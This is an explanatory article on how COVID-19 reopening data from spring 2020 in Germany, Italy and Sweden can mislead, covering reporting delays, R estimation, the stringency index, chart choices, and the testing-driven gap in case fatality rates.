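# Comparing COVID-19 epidemics across countries, and what early reopening data could show about lockdown strategies

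## How countries closed and reopened in spring 2020

In spring 2020 governments across the world restricted public life to slow the spread of COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. They had no vaccine, so they relied on non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures against spread other than drugs and vaccines, such as closing schools or requiring bus passengers to wear masks. From April to June most European governments lifted many of these measures step by step. This reopening began on different dates and followed a different order in each country. Politicians, banks, journalists and scientists then compared the national case curves and drew conclusions about whose approach had worked. What such comparisons can show is a separate question from whether the restrictions did more good than harm, and people on either side of that argument can get the evidence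 wrong.

Most governments moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks around the middle of March 2020, and in most countries this happened before the tenth death. Hale, Angrist and colleagues (2021) report this in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, using a database in which some 400 volunteers recorded the measures of more than 180 countries day by day. Because the closures were so close together, analysts had few differences in policy to compare with the differences in outcome. Governments diverged much more when they lifted measures, so reopening looked like a better opportunity to study the effects of policy.

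### Italy, Germany and Sweden from March to June

Italy was the first European country to close. In late February its government sealed off eleven small towns in Lombardy and Veneto. On 8 March it restricted movement into, out of and within all of Lombardy and fourteen other provinces, and a decree of 9 March extended the restrictions nationwide from 10 March. Restaurants and most shops shut on 12 March. Later that month the government halted industrial production it did not consider essential. People who left home had to carry a signed form stating their reason.

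Italy let a few kinds of shop, including bookshops, reopen from 14 April, but the main steps came later. On 4 May factories and building sites restarted, parks opened and people could visit relatives in their own region. Shops, bars, restaurants and hairdressers reopened on 18 May. Travel between regions and arrivals from most of Europe resumed on 3 June. Schools did not resume ordinary classes until September.

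Germany closed in stages over about two weeks. Wieler, Rexroth and Gottschalk date the ban on gatherings of more than 1,000 people to 10 March in a case study for Exemplars in Global Health. Schools in all sixteen federal states had shut by 19 March. On 22 March Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the state governments agreed on a "contact ban". It allowed no more than two people together in public unless they shared a household, required a distance of 1.5 metres from others, and closed restaurants and many other businesses.

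By 15 April, daily new cases in Germany had fallen from a peak of about 6,000 to about 2,000. That day the same leaders agreed on the first reopenings. Their decision, given in English in the Bundesregierung's *Telephone conference between the Federal Chancellor and the Heads of Government* (2020), allowed shops with up to 800 square metres of floor space to reopen, along with car dealers, bicycle shops and bookshops of any size. Hairdressers and exam classes were to follow from 4 May. The contact rules stayed in force, restaurants stayed shut, and large events remained banned until at least 31 August. The leaders planned to review the epidemic about every two weeks and decide on further steps each time.

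In most German states the first shops opened on 20 April. Ten days later the chancellor and state leaders met again and wrote that it was still too early to judge the openings by reported infections (Bundesregierung, *Telefonschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder*, 2020). On 6 May, in a text published under the same title, they wrote that new infections had stayed low, mainly because citizens had kept to the contact, hygiene and distance rules (Bundesregierung, 2020). All shops could now open, members of two households could meet, and each state could set its own dates for restaurants and hotels. In exchange, the states agreed that any district with more than 50 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants in seven days had to bring in restrictions at once.

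Sweden, which commentators soon used as a comparison country, relied mostly on advice but did impose some binding rules. The government banned gatherings of more than 500 people in mid-March and of more than 50 from 29 March, limited restaurants to table service, and banned visits to care homes from 1 April. Upper secondary schools and universities moved to distance teaching, but schools for children up to about sixteen stayed open, as did shops, restaurants and gyms. The authorities asked people to work from home and avoid unnecessary travel but did not order them to. Sweden therefore has no reopening date to compare with 20 April or 4 May, which makes it hard to place on a chart that aligns countries by the day they reopened.

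### What "lockdown" meant

Here, a lockdown means a legal order that closes much of public life or requires people to stay at home. These orders varied in strictness. People in Italy and France needed a form to go out, while people in Britain, who were also under a stay-at-home order, did not. Wieler and colleagues write that Germany "never issued a curfew", which is true of the national rules. But Saxony allowed people to leave home only for essential reasons such as work, shopping or a medical visit (Xi and Alvarez, 2023, *Germany physical distancing policies and epidemiology from January 2020*). Bavaria had closed two days before the rest of the country, under its own rules, and declined to adopt the two-person limit. Merkel called the national measures guidelines, and the states turned them into law.

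The German states also reopened at different times. According to the Bayerische Staatsregierung (2020), the government of Bavaria, DIY stores and garden centres there could open on 20 April, but bookshops, car dealers and smaller shops had to wait until 27 April. The federal list of 15 April includes DIY stores and garden centres among the shops that were to stay open throughout. So on 20 April, the supposed date of Germany's reopening, Bavaria let shops reopen that the national guidelines had never required to close. Restaurants reopened on 11 May in North Rhine-Westphalia and on 13 May in Rhineland-Palatinate, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. A later account by Xi and Alvarez places the first shop openings in May, but the Bundesregierung (2020) gave 20 April as the date for most states in a text from that month. An analysis of Germany's reopening that used the May date would therefore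 start at least eleven days late.

The meaning of "lockdown" is still no clearer. In August 2026, after Republicans at a congressional hearing attacked the former White House medical adviser Anthony Fauci over the pandemic response, CNN published an article titled *What were the Covid 'lockdowns,' really?* (Kaur, 2026).

### The stringency index

Researchers who compare many countries cannot read every decree, so they use a score. The most common is the stringency index, which Hale and colleagues calculate daily for each country on a scale from 0 to 100. It is the simple average of nine components, which Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* (2021) lists as school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, limits on gatherings, closure of public transport, stay-at-home rules, restrictions on movement within the country, controls on international travel,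 and public information campaigns.

For each component a volunteer picks a level from a short scale. The stay-at-home scale has four levels: 0 for no measure, 1 for a recommendation, 2 for an order with exceptions such as shopping and exercise, and 3 for an order with almost no exceptions. If a rule applies only in part of the country, the formula takes off half a level. The component's score is then

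score = 100 × (level − ½ if the rule is only regional) ÷ highest possible level

France and Britain were both at level 2 out of 3 for stay-at-home rules in spring 2020, which gives each a score of 100 × 2 ÷ 3, or about 67, on that component. The index weights its nine components equally, so this adds about 7.4 points to each country's total. The French form adds nothing to France's score. A government that only advises people to stay at home scores 33 on the component. Equal weighting also means that a full public information campaign and the closure of every school in the country each add about 11 points. Hale and colleagues weighted the components equally for transparency, and they urge researchers to build their own combinations for particular questions.

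Regional rules cause a larger distortion. When a region has a stricter rule than the national one, the database records the stricter rule. If a region with a twentieth of a country's population orders people to stay at home and the other regions do nothing, the country scores 50 on that component, whereas a population-weighted average would be about 3. This matters a good deal for a federation like Germany. Partly for this reason, the team coded the states or provinces of Brazil, the United States and Canada separately, along with the four nations of the United Kingdom.

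The index also covers only written policy, not whether the police enforced a rule or whether people obeyed it, a limit that Hale and colleagues stress. Its nine components also leave out masks, testing and contact tracing. The German states had all introduced some form of mask requirement by 27 April, one week after the first shops reopened, but this did not change the country's stringency score. The index still has some use, since higher scores went with fewer visits to shops, workplaces and stations in phone-location data, though the team calls this association "merely suggestive". But it is a summary of rules, and researchers often use it to measure more than that. In January 2026, *Topological analysis of COVID-19 wave patterns and policy responses in Europe* still used each country's average score over the pandemic as a proxy for how rigorous its policy had been. A country that spends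 one month at 80 and two months at 20 has the same average as a country that stays at 40 throughout.

### From a falling curve to a claim about policy

Four more terms are necessary before the argument from reopening data can be stated exactly.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects at a given time. For example, 100 infected people infect 200 others if R is 2, but only 50 if R is 0.5. Infections grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

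The generation time is the average time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. For the virus of spring 2020, about five days is a reasonable figure for rough calculation. The number of new infections is multiplied by R each generation, so how fast the epidemic grows or shrinks depends on both R and the generation time.

A country with 1,000 new infections per generation and an R of 0.7 would have about 240 per generation after four generations, or twenty days. If it reopened at the start of those twenty days and R rose to 0.9, it would have about 656. A newspaper reader would see only a falling curve in the second case, even though reopening had left the country with almost three times as many new infections as it would otherwise have had.

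The 240 in this example is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same country over the same weeks under a different policy. Nobody can observe it, so analysts have to estimate it from a model, the earlier trend or another country. Every claim that a policy "worked" contains such an estimate, though it is usually unstated.

A confounder is something that affects both the policy and the outcome, or that differs between the countries being compared, so its effect can be mistaken for the policy's. Contact tracing is an example. A government whose health offices can follow up every case will feel safe to reopen early, and that follow-up will also hold infections down afterwards. If the country does well, early reopening gets credit for what contact tracing achieved. Germany's leaders combined reopening and tracing in their decision of 15 April, which opened the shops and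 called for tracing teams of at least five people for every 20,000 inhabitants, alongside a testing capacity of up to 650,000 tests a week.

In May and June 2020, many people inferred that if a country reopened and its case count kept falling, its approach worked. That inference holds only under several conditions. Enough time must have passed for infections from after the reopening to appear in the published count. Testing must have found a roughly constant share of infections, since otherwise the count can fall while infections do not. People must have changed their behaviour when the rules changed, rather than weeks earlier or later. No other influence on transmission, such as masks, tracing or the weather, may have changed in the same weeks, unless the analyst can allow for it. There must be a defensible estimate of what would have happened without the reopening, because cases can keep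 falling even when reopening does harm. The result must also be too large to be due to chance, which is hard to establish when case numbers are low and one slaughterhouse outbreak can move a national figure. Finally, if the conclusion is that another country should copy the approach, that country must resemble the first in whatever made the result possible, including how many people were infected on the day of reopening. The same conditions apply to the opposite inference, that a country's approach failed because cases rose after it reopened.

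## From infection to case curve: delays, alignment and the reproduction number

At the time, health agencies measured the delay between an infection and its appearance in published case counts. This delay determines how soon a case curve can show the effect of a reopening.

### One infection, from exposure to the published count

A person who caught the virus on 20 April 2020, the day the first shops reopened in most German states, would have fallen ill around 25 April, since symptoms begin on average five days after infection. By then they would probably have been infectious for two days. *Schätzung der aktuellen Entwicklung der SARS-CoV-2-Epidemie in Deutschland* (An der Heiden and Hamouda, 2020) sets out these timings for the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency.

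The person then has to see a doctor, take a test and wait for the result. The doctor and the laboratory notify the local health office, which passes the case to the state authority, which passes it to the RKI. In the data up to 13 April, half the cases reached the RKI within seven days of the first symptoms, and most took between five and ten. The infection of 20 April would therefore enter the national count around 2 May, twelve days later. So Germany's leaders were right to write on 30 April that they could not yet learn anything about the shop openings from reported infections. When they agreed on the next, larger round of openings on 6 May, the count included only about four days of infections from after 20 April.

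The delay also changed over time. An der Heiden and Hamouda found that the average time from symptoms to report grew from 6.6 days on 21 March to about 9 days at the end of the month, then shrank to 7.6 by mid-April. When the delay grows by 2.4 days over about ten days, the reports from those ten days cover only seven or eight days of symptom onsets, so the daily count is about a quarter too low. When the delay shrinks again, the count is too high. Changes in the delay can therefore bend the reported curve even if the trend in infections stays the same.

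Many infections never enter the case count because the person has no symptoms, sees no doctor or gets no test, and the share counted varies with each country's testing. Death counts depend less on testing but lag further behind infection. Middelburg and Rosendaal (2020), in *COVID-19: How to make between-country comparisons*, found that cumulative death curves in most of the European countries they compared began to flatten about three weeks after strict measures. They used national curves and did not follow individual patients, so 21 days is only a rough estimate of the delay from infection to reported death. With that delay, a person infected on 20 April who died would appear in the death count around 11 May.

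Offices also close at weekends. In *Estimating the time-varying reproduction number of COVID-19 with a state-space method*, Koyama, Horie and Shinomoto (2021) found that fewer infections were reported at weekends than on weekdays, and that the size of the dip varied widely between countries. Public holidays also lower the counts. On Friday 8 May, Germany's daily count was higher than a week earlier for the first time since the beginning of April, but the previous Friday had been the May Day holiday, as Science Media Center Germany's *SMC Corona Tagesreport* (2020) pointed out. The RKI's table for 17 May showed no new cases in Rhineland-Palatinate because the state had sent no data the day before.

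Even a single country's case total differs between sources. Science Media Center Germany reported 171,879 German cases by the end of 10 May, using data that Johns Hopkins University had collected from news outlets. The RKI's total the next morning was lower, at 169,575, because its figures first had to pass through official reporting channels.

### How the choice of chart changes the ranking

Anyone who plots these counts for several countries has to choose a denominator, a scale and a starting day, and any of these choices can change which country appears to be doing better.

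The German states are a convenient example because they all reported to the same agency. By 17 May, North Rhine-Westphalia had recorded 36,286 cases and the small state of Saarland 2,696, according to the Robert Koch Institute's *Täglicher Lagebericht des RKI zur Coronavirus-Krankheit-2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). North Rhine-Westphalia had thirteen times as many cases but a lower rate, with 202 per 100,000 inhabitants compared with 272 in Saarland. Rates per head can also mislead when an epidemic is concentrated in one region. Middelburg and Rosendaal note that China's curve almost vanishes on a per-capita chart, because the cases from Hubei's severe epidemic are divided by the population of the whole country.

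On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal numbers of cases. If one country falls from 1,000 daily cases to 500 while another rises from 40 to 80, the second country's line stays near the bottom of the chart and its epidemic looks under control. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the two lines move by the same amount in opposite directions. This makes the second country's growth visible, but it also makes the gap between 500 and 80 look small, which doesn't help readers who want to know how many people are ill.

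Many charts in spring 2020 plotted cumulative cases, which can never fall, on a logarithmic scale. Late in a wave, such a curve looks flat almost regardless of how the number of new cases changes. On 10 May, Germany's cumulative count grew by 555 cases, or 0.3 per cent. If new cases had doubled, it would have grown by about 0.6 per cent, a difference too small to see on a chart running from 10 cases to several hundred thousand.

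The effect of choosing a starting day depends on whether the chart shows total cases or cases per head. Suppose Germany and Sweden had identical epidemics per head, with cases doubling every three days. Germany has about eight times as many people, so it would record its hundredth case nine days earlier. On a chart of total cases by days since the hundredth case, the two lines would coincide. With the same alignment but cases per head, Sweden's line would be eight times as high as Germany's. The per-head lines would coincide if plotted by calendar date, so the eightfold gap would come from the alignment, even though all three charts would be accurate.

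Middelburg and Rosendaal tried to get round these problems by starting each country's clock at its first reported death and expressing all later deaths as a percentage of the number on day 25. China and the European countries, which had looked very different on the other charts, then followed almost the same path until early April. They overstate this comparison when they call it unbiased, because dividing by the figure for day 25 forces every curve through 100 per cent on that day, so some of the agreement comes from the method. It also removes differences in the level of deaths, so a country with ten times as many deaths per head as its neighbour can have an identical curve. The method can compare the shapes of epidemics, but linking those shapes to policy requires a separate judgement about what each policy was. Middelburg and Rosendaal put Sweden, which relied mostly on advice, in the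 same policy group as Italy and Germany.

A seven-day average is the least controversial of the usual choices, since it removes the weekend dip in reported cases. But an average of the last seven days is centred on the day three days ago, so it adds three days to the delay. It also spreads a one-day burst of cases over a week.

### Why a failed reopening first looks like a success

The effect of the delay on a reopening can be calculated. Suppose R is 0.8 until a country reopens and 1.2 from that day on. The generation time is 5 days, and each infection appears in the published count 10 days after it happens. Infections then change at these daily rates:

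g_down = −ln(0.8) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.045 before reopening

g_up = ln(1.2) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.036 after reopening

For the first ten days, the published count contains only infections from before the reopening, so it keeps falling whatever the reopening has done. If newspapers print 100 new cases on reopening day, they print 64 on day 10. Only then does the count begin to rise. It has to make up d days of decline at rate g_down by growing at rate g_up, where d is the delay, and this takes d × g_down ÷ g_up days. Adding the first d days gives the time until the count is back at its reopening-day level:

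t = d × (1 + g_down ÷ g_up)

With these numbers, t is about 22 days. For deaths, with a delay of 21 days, it is about 47. The waiting time depends heavily on how far R rises:

| R after reopening | Days until cases regain their reopening-day level (delay 10 days) | Days until deaths do (delay 21 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 | 33 |
| 1.2 | 22 | 47 |
| 1.05 | 56 | 117 |

If reopening raises R to 1.2, the published case count two weeks later is 74, a quarter lower than on reopening day, although true infections have risen by two thirds, from 64 a day to 107. With an R of 1.05, infections also grow from the first day, but the case count does not rise above its reopening-day level for eight weeks. Deaths, which depend less on testing, do not rise above theirs for almost four months.

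The formula also implies that case counts take longer to recover in countries where infections were falling faster before reopening. If R rises to 1.2 on reopening in two countries, from 0.7 in the first and 0.9 in the second, then three weeks later the first has 73 cases for every 100 on reopening day and the second has 121. A journalist would probably write that reopening went well in the first country and badly in the second, although the virus has been spreading at the same rate in both since the day they reopened.

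Real curves are less sharp than this, because delays differ from person to person and governments reopened in several steps. With the German delay of 12 days, the 22 days become about 27. The same delay applies when a country locks down. Cases keep rising for a week or two after the lockdown brings R below 1, so calling it a failure during that time would be the same mistake.

The number of infections at reopening also matters. At an R of 1.2, infections grow 7.7-fold in eight weeks. A country that reopens with 10 new cases a day will have about 77 by then, and a country that reopens with 1,000 will have about 7,700, which could fill hospitals. The first country would take about 18 weeks to reach the level at which the second started. A country that reopens with few infections can therefore be seen as a model for a whole summer, even if the virus is spreading as fast there as in a neighbouring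 country.

### How agencies estimate R from case counts

An analyst who looks at the direction of the curve as well as its level can notice a resurgence sooner. In the example above, the count starts rising on day 10 but doesn't regain its old level until day 22. R is the usual way to express this direction as one number. Agencies couldn't observe R directly, so they estimated it from the same delayed counts.

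An der Heiden and Hamouda describe how the RKI did this in three steps. The first was to establish when each patient fell ill. Health offices had supplied that date for only 62.5 per cent of the 123,016 cases reported by 13 April. For the others, the RKI randomly drew a plausible date based on the delays seen in patients of the same sex and age group, and repeated this 200 times to see how much the guesses affected the results.

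The second step, called nowcasting, corrects for people who are already ill but not yet in the data. If 40 per cent of past cases were reported within a certain number of days, the RKI divides the number of cases reported so far by 0.4. It leaves out the last three days because too few reports have arrived for the correction to be reliable.

The third step is a division. The RKI assumed a generation time of 4 days, so the people who fell ill in one four-day block had, roughly, caught the virus from those who fell ill in the block before:

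R = new illnesses in the latest 4 days ÷ new illnesses in the 4 days before

If 4,000 people fall ill in one block and 3,600 in the next, R is 0.9. R is still right if testing finds only some infections, say one in five, as long as that share is the same in both blocks, because it then cancels out of the ratio. If testing expands between the two blocks, R comes out too high, and An der Heiden and Hamouda warned that this could be happening in Germany.

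The estimate of R also depends on the assumed generation time. AGES, Austria's health agency, used an average of 4.46 days between the start of one patient's symptoms and the start of symptoms in the person they infected (*Update Epidemiologische Parameter des COVID19 Ausbruchs*, 2020), and Koyama and colleagues used 4.7 days. If cases grow by 3.6 per cent a day, R is 1.20 with a generation time of 5 days and 1.16 with one of 4. Small differences between two countries' official R values can therefore come entirely from the method.

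The date attached to an R value is also misleading. The Robert Koch Institute's *Erläuterung der Schätzung der zeitlich variierenden Reproduktionszahl R* (2020) explains that a value published on a given day is based on people who fell ill four to seven days earlier. Given the incubation period, these people were infected 8 to 13 days before publication. The value published on 15 May, for example, described infections from 2 to 7 May.

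Huisman, Scire and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, tested how reliable estimates of R are by simulating epidemics with a known R and trying to recover it. Their method worked well overall, but the estimates for the most recent days were the least stable, especially while R was rising, which is when governments most want to know it. The method's smoothing also blurred sudden changes, so a jump in R on the day of a reopening would look like a gradual rise over the days before and after. An error of up to two days in the assumed delay had little effect on accuracy, but an error of five or ten days reduced it considerably more. They also judged that the uncertainty ranges published by the German and Austrian agencies were too narrow.

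#### Low counts

All these problems get worse when there are few cases. Suppose an outbreak adds 100 patients to the later of two four-day blocks, while the virus spreads as before everywhere else. R rises from 1 to 1.03 if each block would otherwise have held 4,000 patients, but from 1 to 1.25 if each would have held 400.

Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, a thinly populated German state, had an estimated ten or fewer new illnesses a day in late April. The RKI estimated its R at 1.0 for 23 April, 1.6 for 24 April and 2.5 for 25 April, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 4.8 for the last. The German government published these figures in its reply to a parliamentary question, *Veröffentlichung des R-Wertes für SARS-CoV-2 in den Bundesländern* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020). The government added that a high R was a reason to look closer but could not justify measures by itself. Austria's agency gave no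 R for days when the estimate would have been based on fewer than 12 cases.

Berlin applied the same caution in its rules, which required the city to act only if two of its three warning lights turned red. The lights tracked R, new infections and intensive care beds. DocCheck (2020) reported that the light for R turned red in early June, after three consecutive values above 1.2. The other two lights stayed green. The city then had 5.1 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants a week, about a tenth of the level at which German districts had to bring back restrictions.

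### Germany in May: a rise that came too soon

The RKI's R was 0.65 on Wednesday 6 May, when Merkel and the state leaders announced the second round of reopening, and above 1 three days later. The table combines R values from DW's *Restrictions eased, German infection rate remains above 1* (2020) and Reuters with infection dates derived from the RKI's explanation of its method.

| R published on | Value | Infections it describes |
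|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 0.65 | 23–28 April |
| 8 May | 0.83 | 25–30 April |
| 9 May | 1.10 | 26 April–1 May |
| 10 May | 1.13 | 27 April–2 May |
| 11 May | 1.07 | 28 April–3 May |
| 12 May | 0.94 | 29 April–4 May |

None of these values includes infections from after 6 May. The first value to include any appeared on 15 May, and the first based entirely on later infections appeared on 20 May. Restaurants in North Rhine-Westphalia opened on 11 May, and the first value based entirely on infections from that day onward appeared on 24 May.

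Many people connected the two events anyway. Busvine reported for Reuters on 10 May that Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democratic MP and epidemiologist, expected that "we will return to exponential growth" and blamed poorly prepared loosening. On the American radio network NPR two days later, Kelly, Poggioli and colleagues discussed "a bit of a stumble with this reopening", and their correspondent in Rome said Italy was moving slowly to avoid "a surge as in Germany". Near the end of the same broadcast, the correspondent in Berlin mentioned that the figure reflected data from more than a week earlier, which ruled out the reopening as its cause. The RKI had written on 9 May that it was too early to infer whether new infections would keep falling or rise again.

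The timing does not rule out an effect of the earlier openings, since all six values describe infections from after 20 April. But the evidence that R had risen above 1 was weak. Science Media Center Germany noted at the time that the uncertainty ranges of the first two values above 1 both included 1. After more reports came in, the RKI revised the value published on 10 May from 1.13 to 1.02. The Local's *Germany’s coronavirus infection rate drops below critical value of 1* (2020) quoted the institute's vice-president, Lars Schaade, who thought that recent outbreaks in slaughterhouses had pushed the number up.

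On 14 May the RKI began to publish a second, steadier R. It divides the number of new illnesses over seven days by the number over the seven-day period that ended four days earlier. This smooths out variation between weekdays and reduces the effect of a single outbreak, but it also means that the estimate reflects older infections, from 8 to 16 days earlier. For 6 to 10 May, the seven-day R was between 0.89 and 0.94. If the RKI had relied on it from the start, it would probably not have reported a rise above 1.

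Later counts allow a rough check on the easing of 6 May. The RKI's cumulative total rose by about 730 cases a day between 10 and 17 May. From then until 1 June, when it reached 181,815 (Robert Koch Institute, 2020), it rose by about 500 a day. If R had jumped from 0.8 to 1.2 on 6 May, the second average would have been slightly higher than the first, even with a delay of 12 days. It was about a third lower, which is evidence against a jump of that size. The easing may still have had an effect, because cases might have fallen faster without it, and many of the infections from reopened restaurants would have been reported too late to be included.

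### Germany in June: one slaughterhouse

In May, the government of North Rhine-Westphalia tested workers at meat plants across the state. By early June, these tests had found only eight infections at the Tönnies plant in the district of Gütersloh, according to the state's *Bericht zur Lage in OWL* (2020). The number then rose slowly until 14 June, when it began to rise steeply. By 21 June, the authorities had recorded 1,331 cases at the plant, CNN (2020) reported. Between 26 March and 8 June, the whole district had never had more than 26 new cases in a day, according to Uni Essen (2020).

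Germany's national R then rose, with Euronews (2020) reporting four-day values of 0.86 on 18 June, 1.79 on 20 June and 2.88 on 21 June. The steadier seven-day value rose from 1.00 to 2.03 in two days. Taken literally, an R of 2.88 with a generation time of four days would mean that infections multiply fortyfold in two weeks.

The RKI attributed the rise mainly to local outbreaks, which had a large effect because there were so few cases elsewhere, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose 350 people a day were falling ill in the rest of Germany, or 1,400 in each four-day block. Adding 1,331 patients to the later block gives an R of 2,731 ÷ 1,400, or 1.95, with no change in transmission outside the plant. In late March, when about 4,000 people a day were falling ill, the same outbreak would have raised R from 1 to only 1.08. Other clusters pushed the June figure higher, and DW named Warendorf,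 Magdeburg and the Berlin district of Neukölln. Nowcasting probably did too, because it scales up recent counts to allow for many cases not yet reported, whereas mass testing at a plant finds most cases at once.

Targeted testing also made the outbreak look faster than it was. An expert quoted in Science Media Center Germany's *Großer Corona-Ausbruch in Schlachthof und Schulschließungen* thought the virus had probably been spreading unnoticed in the plant for some time before the testing, so infections that had built up over a longer period entered the statistics within a few days. The outbreak was still serious, and the state reimposed restrictions on about 640,000 people in Gütersloh and neighbouring Warendorf (Bloomberg, 2020). But analysts needed figures for each district to tell whether a rise in the national R came from one very large cluster, which can arise largely by chance, or from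 a slow increase across the country, which might have pointed to the reopening as the cause.

R then fell as abruptly as it had risen. By 25 June the four-day value was back down to 0.72 and the seven-day value to 1.17, according to investingLive (2020). The same calculation explains much of the fall. The outbreak's cases first raise the numerator, then move into the denominator four days later. In the simplified example, this lowers R from 1.95 to 1,400 ÷ 2,731, or 0.51, even though people outside the plant keep infecting others at the same rate.

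## Testing and age: why Germany and Italy reported such different fatality rates

The case fatality rate (CFR) is recorded deaths divided by recorded cases. Cliffe (2020), in *Why are Germany and Austria’s coronavirus death rates so low?*, put it at around 10 per cent in Italy and 0.7 per cent in Germany on 28 March 2020. Much of this gap reflected which infections each country had found and how old the people with those infections were, although many people took it as a sign that Germany was handling the epidemic better.

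Germany's reported fatality rate also rose quickly. By 19 March the RKI had counted 20 deaths among 10,999 cases, or 0.18 per cent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Dissecting Germany's low coronavirus death rate* (2020). Two weeks later the rate was 1.2 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent in Italy, according to Stafford's *Covid-19: Why Germany's case fatality rate seems so low* (2020). By the end of June it was 4.6 per cent in Germany and 14.0 per cent in Italy.

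### The explanations offered at the time

Two Italian members of the European Parliament asked why Germans were "quasi immune" (The Week's *Behind Germany’s low coronavirus death rate*). Most experts first pointed to testing. Christian Drosten, a virologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, told Stafford that German laboratories had begun testing in January and had found many mild cases in younger people, while other countries tested small numbers of older, severely ill patients. Perrigo (2020) reports in *Why Is Germany's Coronavirus Death Rate So Low?* that by 20 March, German laboratories could run about 160,000 tests a week, roughly as many as they had run in the two months to 15 March.

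Drosten also suggested that younger people had brought the virus home from ski holidays in Italy and Austria, though he called this only a hypothesis. He noted that Germany had so far seen few outbreaks in care homes. Germany's known cases were certainly younger, with a median age of 46 compared with 63 in Italy, according to Perrigo. Hospital capacity may also have mattered, since Germany had 29.2 intensive care beds per 100,000 people and Italy had 12.5. Dowd, Andriano and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic science aids in understanding the spread and fatality rates of COVID-19*, suggested that the virus could have reached old people early in Italy because many Italians live near their parents and see them daily. CEBM's *Global Covid-19 Case Fatality Rates* also listed smoking, antibiotic resistance and the way Italy recorded deaths as possible explanations.

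Some writers credited government policy for Germany's low fatality rate, but they disagreed about how quickly the government had acted. Stafford described Germany's response under the heading "Swift action", whereas RMIT University's *Covid-19 in Germany* called the federal response "relatively slow and reactive". A ban on gatherings that prevents half of all infections also prevents about half of the cases and deaths, so the CFR stays about the same. Such a ban can lower the CFR only indirectly, for instance by keeping hospitals from filling up or by protecting old people more than young ones.

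### How the share of infections found sets the fatality rate

The risk of dying from an infection is the infection fatality rate (IFR), which is deaths divided by all infections, including those that nobody recorded. What separates it from the CFR is ascertainment, the share of infections that testing finds. Suppose 100,000 people catch the virus and the IFR is 1 per cent, so that 1,000 of them die. A country that finds a tenth of the infections records 10,000 cases and a CFR of 10 per cent. A country that finds half of them records 50,000 cases and a CFR of 2 per cent. If both record all their deaths, then

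CFR = IFR ÷ ascertainment

Early in the pandemic, countries commonly missed a large share of infections. *Coronavirus disease 2019 in Italy* (Grossi, Zanus and Felice, 2020) cites an estimate that 86 per cent of infections went undocumented before Wuhan shut down in January, which would make the case fatality rate about seven times the infection fatality rate.

Two extreme cases show how much a fatality rate depends on which infections are counted. Three hospitals in northern Italy counted only the patients they had admitted, and 504 of those 1,697 people died, a CFR of 29.7 per cent (*Fatality rate and predictors of mortality in an Italian cohort*). On the cruise ship Diamond Princess, doctors ran 3,063 tests among 3,711 passengers and crew and found 619 infections, about half of them in people without symptoms. Seven of the infected people had died by late March, or 1.1 per cent, although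 two thirds of those infected were in their sixties or seventies (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020, *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*). Seven deaths are too few for a precise rate, but they make it hard to believe that 10 per cent of all infected Italians were dying.

The formula also changes what the German and Italian figures imply about the size of the two epidemics. On 21 April, Germany had about 143,000 cases and 4,600 deaths, and Italy 184,000 cases and 24,600 deaths, according to *The first 8 weeks of the Austrian SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Per head of population, Italy had 1.8 times as many cases but 7.4 times as many deaths. If an infection was equally dangerous in both countries and both counted deaths in the same way, Italy had also had 7.4 times as many infections per head, and confirmed cases made the two epidemics look far more alike than they were. Germany's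 low CFR was weak evidence of better treatment, but its lower number of deaths per head was a real difference that counting more mild cases could not explain.

#### Why the German rate kept rising

While an epidemic grows, the CFR is too low because deaths are counted later than cases. The German delays used above are 12 days from infection to the case count and 21 days from infection to the death count, so deaths are counted nine days after their cases. If cumulative cases double every three days, they grow eightfold in those nine days, and the CFR is an eighth of its eventual value. The German epidemiologist Dietrich Rothenbacher warned of this in March, telling Perrigo that "fatality numbers always have a lag-time".

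Iosa, Paolucci and Morone (2020), in *Covid-19: A Dynamic Analysis of Fatality Risk in Italy*, found that the curve of deaths in Italy lagged the curve of positive tests by only one to three days. They considered this too short for the natural course of the disease and attributed it to the way the health service managed cases. Many Italians were probably tested only once they were gravely ill. Early testing therefore lowered Germany's CFR in March by adding mild cases to the denominator and by lengthening the time between when a patient was counted as a case and when, if they died, they were counted as a death.

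### Test numbers and test positivity

Italy had tested slightly more than Germany by mid-April, with 17,800 tests per million inhabitants against 16,900, according to Tosi, Verde and Verde (2020) in *Clarification of Misleading Perceptions of COVID-19 Fatality and Testing Rates in Italy*. They concluded that Italy's fatality rate was in line with the rest of the world. Belgium and Britain did have case fatality rates close to Italy's 12.8 per cent, but Germany's was 2.7 per cent. When they excluded Lombardy, the worst-hit region, Italy's rate was still 9.6 per cent.

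Ascertainment depends on how many tests a country runs for each infection, who takes them and when. Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, is a rough guide. When it is high, a country is probably testing mainly people who are obviously ill and missing many other infections. Tosi and colleagues put it at 14.8 per cent in Italy and 8.0 per cent in Germany. The German figure looks slightly low, since the 123,016 cases reported to the RKI by 13 April would make it about 9.5 per cent, but Italy's is still higher.

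Italy restricted its testing on 25 February, when its health ministry told regions to give priority to people with symptoms who needed hospital care. Most regions complied, but Veneto went on testing widely. *Extensive Testing May Reduce COVID-19 Mortality* (Di Bari, Balzi and colleagues, 2020) found that test positivity over the following month averaged 8.0 per cent in Veneto and 33.7 per cent in Lombardy. About 40 per cent of Italy's confirmed cases were in hospital in late March, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in China, and Italian regions with a larger share of cases in hospital had higher CFRs (Barone-Adesi, Ragazzoni and Schmid, 2020, *Investigating the Determinants of High Case-Fatality Rate for Coronavirus Disease 2019*).

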